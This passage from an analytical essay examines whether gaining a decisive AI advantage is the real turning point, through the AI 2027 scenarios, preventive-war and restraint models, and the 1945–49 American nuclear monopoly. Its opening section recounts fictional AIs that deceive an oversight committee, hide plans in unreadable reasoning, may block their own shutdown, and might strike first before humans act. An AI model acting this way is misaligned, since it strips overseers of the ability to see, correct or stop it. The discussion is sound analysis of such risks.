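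### Was the vote really the decisive moment?

The race ending includes more chances to change course after the vote. In November the Chinese leader, frightened by evidence that AI systems may be out of control, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The Americans decline because they are winning. The committee also decides to give Agent-5 more independence. Either decision might have gone differently, but by then Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people and ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. In December the people involved still have the formal powers they had in October, but they are much less able to use them well.

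Alexander also points to an earlier choice, OpenBrain's decision to let its AI systems think and communicate in a code that people cannot read. This made the systems more capable, but nobody could check what they were planning. He hopes that real researchers who face this choice will remember that it doomed humanity in the story. If OpenBrain had insisted on readable reasoning from the beginning, the committee might never have needed to vote on circumstantial evidence. But a company two months ahead of its rival would have found it hard to accept a weaker system, and the slowdown ending shows how quickly such a system can lose the lead.

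We can't learn from the scenario how much a real vote would matter, because its writers chose the endings. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and they admit that the result relies on optimistic assumptions about aligning AI. One of these is that OpenBrain could lock Agent-4's shared memory without interference from Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and might well find out in time to interfere. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, reconsiders the assumption that OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down. It also gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it, which is closer to the real situation in 2026 and would make a pause by one company even harder to justify.

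The slowdown ending is a more useful illustration of how internal rules bind a holder. In November 2027 the committee decides that its members, their staff and their AI assistants can all read every conversation anyone has with the AI, to stop members from plotting against one another. Four months later the rule affects the presidential election. The AI would be the best campaign adviser in the world, but no member can consult it secretly, so the committee agrees to give both parties equal access. A rule that ten or twenty people adopted to protect themselves thus closes off one route to dictatorship.

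Even in the ending of *AI 2027* in which people stay in control, a small committee has an enormous choice after it gains the advantage. It can surrender its power to Congress and the public or keep it for good, and the scenario leaves open which it eventually does. Some members might sincerely want to share power, and a divided committee would find it hard to act against Congress. Others might be ambitious, or afraid of what a superintelligent investigator would find in their past. The scenario suggests that the members would probably have settled this among themselves in 2028, while the public still thought everything was undecided.

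### Moving the decision to governments

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 successor to that scenario, different people make the main decision, and they make it earlier. The American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do so through slower research, more openness from AI laboratories, and power spread across more companies and countries. Semafor describes the central idea as a temporary pause in frontier research so that the industry can prepare for safe development.

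In *AI 2027*, ten people decide within weeks whether to trust a particular system. The decision in *AI 2040* is whether to let that situation arise at all. If power really were spread across many companies and countries, perhaps nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and no single holder could decide the future. If somebody still gained one in 2040, they would probably inherit rules that governments had spent a decade writing.

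The time available also affects who can take part. Alexander thinks that if AI moves as fast as in *AI 2027*, nobody will have time to pass laws or organise a mass movement, so safety will depend on a few company leaders, alignment researchers, and employees willing to complain. He suggests requiring companies to publish their arguments that a system is safe, which would raise the number of people examining those arguments from tens to hundreds. A ten-year delay would widen participation far more, but the plan for one depends on two governments agreeing before they have seen the danger. Kokotajlo himself presents the plan as a proposal, not a forecast, in a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

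### Rivals who see the advantage coming

A holder may also lose its choice if somebody else acts first. If China learns that the United States will have superintelligence three months before China, Alexander expects it to consider whether to submit or do something dramatic, such as attacking American data centres. He also thinks this could be an opportunity for a deal, perhaps for a joint international project, but does not say how likely that is.

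Political scientists have long studied similar situations. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard demonstration that a coming shift in power can make negotiations fail and lead to war, even if both sides know everything about each other. This happens because the rising power cannot bind itself to treat the declining one well later.

In an invented example, the present year is worth 5 units and all later years together are worth 100. The declining state now has 40% of everything, which comes to 42 units if that share never changes. If it went to war today, it would have a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is therefore worth 42 − 10, or 32 units, to the declining state, so it prefers peace as long as present terms last.

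Now suppose its rival will gain a decisive advantage next year and take everything after that. The declining state can expect only 2 units, its share of this year, or 5 if the rival gives up its own share. War is now its better choice. Lasting peace would still be better for both sides, and would give the rival 63 units instead of 53 from war. The rival would promise such a peace today, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

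The declining state will usually be unsure whether any of this will happen. If q is the probability that it will lose everything after this year, peace is worth 42 − 40q to it. This falls below the 32 units it expects from war when q is above 0.25, so a state that puts the danger at 20% will wait. The damage from war matters just as much. If fighting did 40 units of damage to the state instead of 10, as it might between nuclear powers, war would be worth only 2 units to it, and attacking would never be better than waiting.

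A state loses much less by sabotaging a rival than by going to war with it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they think the threat could deter everyone from trying. In the numerical example, suppose that the declining state loses 4 units by using sabotage, and that sabotage always preserves the present balance. The state would then prefer sabotage to waiting once q passed 0.1. If sabotage worked only half the time, q would have to pass 0.2. Neither figure includes the risk of retaliation by the victim.

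If sabotage works as its advocates hope, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the decisions that matter are about how close to superintelligence a state may go before its rivals respond. But the threat works only if rivals can see how close the leader is, can do damage that takes a long time to repair, and are willing to risk a war. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. Striking data centres would be more reliable but riskier, because both leading countries have nuclear weapons.

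Their October 2026 paper gives other reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and officials who have never seen it may dismiss it as science fiction. A data centre training an AI model also looks harmless, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over it. But the paper also notes that the United States risked such a war during the Cuban missile crisis. It suggests that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, most likely if the rival's AI were visibly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. By then the rival's systems might be close to decisive, so the state would have very little time to act.

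Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who studied the question at RAND, among those who think it least likely. The numerical example suggests why. A small change in a government's expected losses from war, or in its estimate of the danger, can lead the government to attack instead of wait, and nobody has good evidence about either number.

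Fear of a rival can also remove the leader's options. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. The committee in *AI 2027* reasons this way when it votes to keep Agent-4. Its members are not yet under attack, and China may not intend to dominate them, but they act as though slowing down would mean defeat. If enough officials think this way, the leader will gain its advantage using systems it does not trust and has no time to examine.

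The same logic could apply between people and AI systems. If people feared that an AI was about to gain the advantage, they would want to shut it down, and an AI that expected this would want to act first. Rendall and colleagues think both sides might have an incentive to strike even if both would rather cooperate. In the race ending of *AI 2027* this never happens, because Agent-5 conceals the danger so well that people see no reason to act.

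### Promising restraint in advance

A state could try to avoid preventive attacks by convincing its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint. They argue that governments should weigh it against other strategies, but do not claim that it is the best one. Some critics call it a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that it serves American interests, since even a war that the United States won would be extremely damaging. As a precedent, they note that during the Cold War the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace stable rather than to maximise its chance of winning a nuclear war.

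Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest think this dismisses the possibility of trust too quickly, but they agree that trust would be difficult, for two reasons. An advantage this large would change the holder's incentives so much that a penalty that deters it today might not deter it later. The holder's intentions could also change, because new leaders might take over or the prospect of total power might corrupt the current ones.

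Diplomatic assurances are the easiest promises to make and the weakest, because a leader gives up nothing by making them. A public promise is stronger, since a leader who breaks it will look dishonest. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate the next time, but a state that dominated the world would not need their cooperation.

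Patell and Guest explain why, in this case, a government cannot instead prove its good intentions through an expensive display, such as dismantling weapons. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 units to both a government that would show restraint and an aggressive one, but the aggressive one would also gain 80 from dominating everyone afterwards. If the display costs 15, both will pay for it, so rivals learn nothing. If it costs 30, only the aggressive government will, so a very expensive display could even be a bad sign.

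The penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its word. One way to arrange this is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to act fast, though, because a government able to disarm a great power could probably send troops to recover its chips.

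The deposit would also have to be large. In the example above, an aggressive government would gain 80 units by breaking its promise, so deterring it would require a deposit of more than 80. Governments are unlikely to agree to stake that much. Fast growth would also shrink a fixed deposit relative to the economy. If the American economy grew by 30% a year, a deposit worth 10% of its output would be worth only about 0.7% of output ten years later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

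The most ambitious promises would make an attack impossible. Developers could train every powerful American AI system to refuse to help with an attack, or build weapons that physically could not fire except in response to aggression. Patell and Guest point to locks that already prevent anyone from firing certain nuclear weapons without authorisation, although these restrain individuals, not the government that owns the weapons.

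Training AI systems to refuse would be hard, and proving to rivals that it had been done would be even harder. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's internal parameters can easily undo much of its training. Rivals would need to inspect the known systems without learning how to build them, and to know that no secret data centre contained an unrestricted one. Even an AI that refused to plan a war might help invent materials or medicines that led to new weapons. The United States would have to give up a great deal of useful research to close every such route.

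In the United States, companies are building the most powerful AI, and rivals might not accept that a company's intentions are separate from the government's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers regarded the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A government that wanted others to believe its promise might therefore have to make its companies keep it too.

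### How much a promise has to achieve

A rival does not need to be certain of its safety to choose not to go to war, and here Patell and Guest are more optimistic. To fear destruction, a rival has to believe that AI can confer a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose the rival gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second a probability of 0.6 if the first is true, and takes the third for granted. Its estimated probability of destruction is then 0.30, above the 0.25 at which the declining state in the earlier example preferred war. If American promises reduced the third probability from 1 to 0.7, the total would fall to 0.21 and the rival would wait. Even unreliable promises might therefore prevent a war.

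The promise might not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe only that the United States would hold back until then. This favours measures that a government could adopt soon and a successor would need time to undo, such as laws giving Congress earlier notice of covert operations, or public rules for changing how military AI systems behave. Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough, but think that several together might be. Some measures could backfire, though. Special rules for AI weapons, for example, might make rivals suspect that such weapons already exist.

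This kind of restraint also differs from Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead, spend part of it on safety, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes both that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. They add that an American monopoly might produce a dictator in the United States. Promises made before the advantage arrives would address the risk of attack directly, but they would reduce the danger of dictatorship only if they also bound the president at home.

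How well these promises work affects when the future is decided. Suppose laws and safeguards reduce the chance that a holder would dominate its rivals from 50% to 10%. The uncertainty about the holder's conduct then falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The government therefore settles more than half of the question when it adopts the safeguards, perhaps years before anyone has the advantage. A perfect guarantee would move the whole choice to that earlier date, and gaining the advantage would only show whether the engineers had built the safeguards properly.

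If promises to limit the use of the advantage fail, the holder can still choose how to use it. The United States had that choice after 1945, when no binding agreement limited what it could do with its atomic monopoly. But rivals know that the promises have failed, and they may not wait to see what the holder chooses. A rival government then has to decide, with poor information and little time, whether to attack before the advantage exists. Laws that require Congress to approve a first strike leave the choice open until the last moment and give it to more people.

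## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 as a test

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American nuclear monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The monopoly is the best-documented case of a state briefly holding a weapon no rival had, and declassified records show much of what American leaders knew and which options they rejected. Neither view of the turning point is right about all three questions: who gained the bomb, whether the United States used its monopoly to dominate, and what lasting order followed.

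### Why the United States got the bomb first

By the start of the Second World War, scientists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was theoretically possible. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Britain was the first to start a concerted programme, and the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union soon followed. So in 1939, any of these five countries might have gained the monopoly.

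Decisions over the next four years removed most of that uncertainty. In October 1941 the United States began what became the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. In 1942 German officials judged that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their research small. Britain had more urgent uses for its resources, so it paused its own programme and joined the American one as a junior partner, sending its experts to work on it.

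The American decision probably mattered more than the German one. Germany would have had to build huge factories while Allied aircraft bombed it, so a bolder choice in 1942 might still have failed. But if the United States had held back, probably nobody would have had a bomb by 1945.

Suppose an observer in 1939 gave each of the five countries an equal chance of building the bomb first, which amounts to 2.3 bits of uncertainty. If the same observer in late 1943 gave the United States a 95% chance and divided the rest among Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, the uncertainty would be below 0.4 bits. On these invented figures, more than four fifths of the uncertainty about who would get the bomb first was gone over a year and a half before it existed.

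This was less clear to the people involved. Many Allied scientists feared a German bomb until late 1944, when intelligence officers found that Germany was far from building one. But in September 1944 the US government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the first American test.

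### How many bombs, and how to deliver them

The monopoly was much weaker than the public supposed. The Department of Energy (1993) published the official size of the stockpile only after the Cold War had ended:

| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1951 | 438 |

Older, higher estimates still circulate. The *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* from the NRDC, an American environmental group, lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948.

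Even the official figures overstate the strength of the early arsenal. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for only seven bombs, none of them assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) adds that the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few they had, and that technical problems threatened to shut down part of the reactor complex that made the plutonium. Someone present when President Truman learned the true state of the arsenal that year recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

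Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The stockpile did not reach that number until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

Aircraft that could carry atomic weapons were also scarce. At the end of the war the United States had 46 B-29 bombers modified to carry them, and only 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. The B-29 could not fly from America to most Soviet targets and back, so an attack would have depended on bases in Britain and elsewhere. Bombers with a longer range began to arrive in 1948, but the air force did not fully deploy them until 1951.

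Zaidi and Dafoe report that poor intelligence also made it immensely difficult for planners to choose targets, and that the Soviet atomic facilities were widely scattered. To prevent the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, a state would have needed above all to find and destroy those facilities.

### The Harmon report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The committee examined the war plan of the time, Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. In January 1949 the United States had 56 atomic bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, too few to drop one on each area.

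The committee delivered its top-secret report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, on 12 May 1949. Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. They concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet government capitulate or seriously weaken its control, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though fuel shortages would gradually slow them.

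These figures were optimistic because the officers had instructions to assume that every planned bomb would reach its target, though Soviet defences might have stopped a substantial share of the bombers. The Joint Chiefs were examining separately how many bombs would reach their targets.

The committee still considered the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war industry, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". It saw atomic bombing as one part of a larger war that armies would also have to fight. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, but noted that the oil industry would suffer far more than Soviet industry on average, and called the predictions about Soviet morale informed opinions on a controversial subject.

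### Was the advantage decisive?

Historians disagree about whether the United States could have defeated the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, partly because the answer depends on the year. In 1946 the United States could have destroyed a few cities. By the summer of 1949 it could have done enormous damage, and its own factories, which Soviet bombers could hardly reach, would have gone on making bombs. Historians can reasonably conclude that the Soviet Union would eventually have lost a war of several years, but they have far less evidence that the United States could have won quickly in 1947.

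Whether the American monopoly was decisive depends on what the United States wanted to achieve as much as on the date. Astral Codex Ten claims that a country with nuclear weapons, and the will to use them, automatically wins every conflict with a country that has none. That may be true if winning means inflicting more damage, but the Soviet Union could have responded to an attack on its cities by occupying Western Europe. It kept about 175 divisions after demobilising, while the Western powers had roughly 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of Western Europe outside Britain. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even limited strikes would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet Union occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Those were the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

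Historians also have trouble measuring how much the monopoly achieved without a war. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, became more willing to cooperate with Moscow in late 1945 after he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land and water routes to Berlin despite the monopoly. Truman responded with an airlift and sent B-29s to Britain, but Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the planes were not nuclear bombers. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, perhaps because the bomb deterred it or because it was too exhausted to try. American military leaders in the late 1940s generally believed that Moscow wanted to avoid war anyway.

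The American government could not settle the matter even when the monopoly ended. The intelligence branches of the State Department, the army, the navy and the air force dissented from the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, and they also disagreed with one another.

The advantage was probably never decisive in Bostrom's sense. The United States could have destroyed a great deal and might have won a long war, but it did not have the bombs, intelligence or soldiers to rule the Soviet Union.

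### Plans to give up the monopoly

Some people wanted to share control of the bomb before it existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating. Bohr thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, but their meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

By March 1946 a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had written a detailed plan for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not work, because a country could hide what it was doing. They proposed that a United Nations authority own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would have them all.

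Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the United Nations that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his revised version of the proposal, violators would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

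Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

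Baruch and Gromyko argued at length about the veto, but several critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, since any country that broke the treaty would face a threat of war with or without a vote. The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a much bigger problem. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

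Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because inspectors who saw enough of the Soviet Union to reassure Washington would also have learned where American bombers should strike. Neither government could easily commit itself to behaving well later, and the same problem makes a coming decisive advantage so dangerous.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have secured international control of nuclear weapons. They think Stalin was determined to have his own bomb after Hiroshima, and that many American officials supported international control only while they had to give up nothing for it. Agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less rivalry over Europe. If they are right, the United States had much less choice in 1946 than its monopoly suggests, because shared control also depended on Stalin, who did not want it.

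### Threats and preventive war

Others wanted to use the monopoly before it disappeared. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity". Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that American bombers would destroy Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

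The philosopher Bertrand Russell is a surprising name on this side, because he was famous as a pacifist. In October 1945 he argued that the United States should lead a confederation of states and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it, and never called for an immediate and unconditional attack. Perkins (1994) also distinguishes between conditional and unconditional calls for war. But an audience member at one of Russell's speeches remembered him concluding that America had to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

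The distinction between a threat and an attack would have mattered less in practice if Stalin was as determined as Zaidi and Dafoe believe. He would probably have refused the American demands, and the United States would then have had to fight or back down. Russell himself thought a negotiated agreement unlikely.

The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have gone further. Astral Codex Ten reports that he wanted to attack in 1947, but the evidence for that date is weak. His best-known remark on the subject, that he would rather bomb the Russians today than tomorrow, comes from a magazine article published after his death in 1957, and writers usually date the remark to about 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

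It is hard to tell how many officers agreed with him. Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread in the postwar American military, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first violated a powerful national ideal.

### Why the monopoly passed without a new order

Truman never came close to ordering an attack. Most Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. The United States also had only 13 bombs and few known targets in 1947, so an attack then would have risked a long war for an uncertain result.

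American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, which removed much of the urgency to start a war while they held it. The air force expected a Soviet bomb by 1952, the army in 1960 and the navy in 1965. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Some officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. An accurate forecast might have made an attack more likely, though it might equally have made American leaders more serious about negotiating.

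Building and using the bomb helped to end the American monopoly. The bombing of Japan led Stalin to speed up his own bomb programme. British scientists such as Klaus Fuchs had passed him secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the American government published a semi-technical account of the project six days after Hiroshima. Soviet officials had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

American public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, about when the United States was finally acquiring enough bombs to fight one. The opportunity for a decisive advantage may therefore have been greatest just after the monopoly ended, when the Soviet Union still had very few bombs. A monopoly is not the same as a decisive advantage, and a country that loses its monopoly need not lose its chance at a decisive advantage.

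### How the two views score

| Question | What the record suggests | Which view does better |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained the bomb? | Largely settled by 1943, through industrial strength and a few government decisions | Settled earlier |
| Did the holder use its advantage to dominate? | No. American leaders rejected attack, but few bombs and poor intelligence had already made it unattractive | Divided |
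| What lasting order followed? | No American world government and no international control. An arms race followed | Neither fully |

The view that earlier events settle the outcome works best for explaining who got the bomb first. Industrial strength was a critical antecedent because it helped determine that a democracy, rather than Nazi Germany, would have the first bomb. But nothing that happened by 1943 made it certain that the United States would let its advantage lapse. A government like Hitler's, with the same factories, might well have attacked.

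The American monopoly gives some support to the view that gaining the advantage is the turning point, because American choices after August 1945 still mattered. Truman's government demobilised its armies quickly and built few bombs at first, which made force less attractive later. The decisive period thus lasted several years, and most of the people making the choices were thinking about budgets, soldiers' families and European recovery rather than world order.

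The third question is the hardest for the turning-point view, whose fourth premise is that the holder's choice will persist. No American choice produced lasting control, and Stalin's decision to build a bomb shaped what came next as much as any American decision did. By Capoccia and Kelemen's account, the period could still count as a critical juncture if leaders had narrowly rejected a real possibility of domination or international control, but the evidence suggests that neither was very close.

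Supporters of the turning-point view could fairly reply that this case does not test it, because the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage. But that reply leaves them without a historical example, and the case shows how easily people can mistake a spectacular new weapon for a decisive one.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The American atomic stockpile grew more than threefold a year between 1947 and 1949, as fast as some AI trends, but only because people restored production at existing plants and designed bombs that used fissile material more efficiently. The bombs could not improve themselves. If AI systems speed up AI research, a four-year lead could bring far more than a larger stockpile of the same weapon. The follower could also be in a much worse position. Stalin needed only a few working bombs to begin restoring the balance, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see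 no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding strategic value.

The United States also needed the consent of its population and allies. In January 1946 American soldiers abroad demonstrated to be sent home, and Truman gave way to public pressure for faster demobilisation. An attack would have required aircrews, bases in allied countries, voters willing to accept another war, and armies to occupy what the bombs had destroyed. Allies who expected Soviet troops in their capitals had good reason to object. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might let the holder of a decisive advantage act without most of these people, so American restraint in 1947 is weak evidence that such a holder would be restrained.

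Private companies are building advanced AI, whereas governments owned the early bombs, so a company might gain the advantage before its government has decided what to do with it. Other governments might also find it harder to agree on the danger. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima by the time Baruch spoke, but the risks of AI are less visible and more theoretical.

The American monopoly is one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed its outcome. Stalin might have died in 1945, or spies might have told Washington in 1948 exactly how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb.
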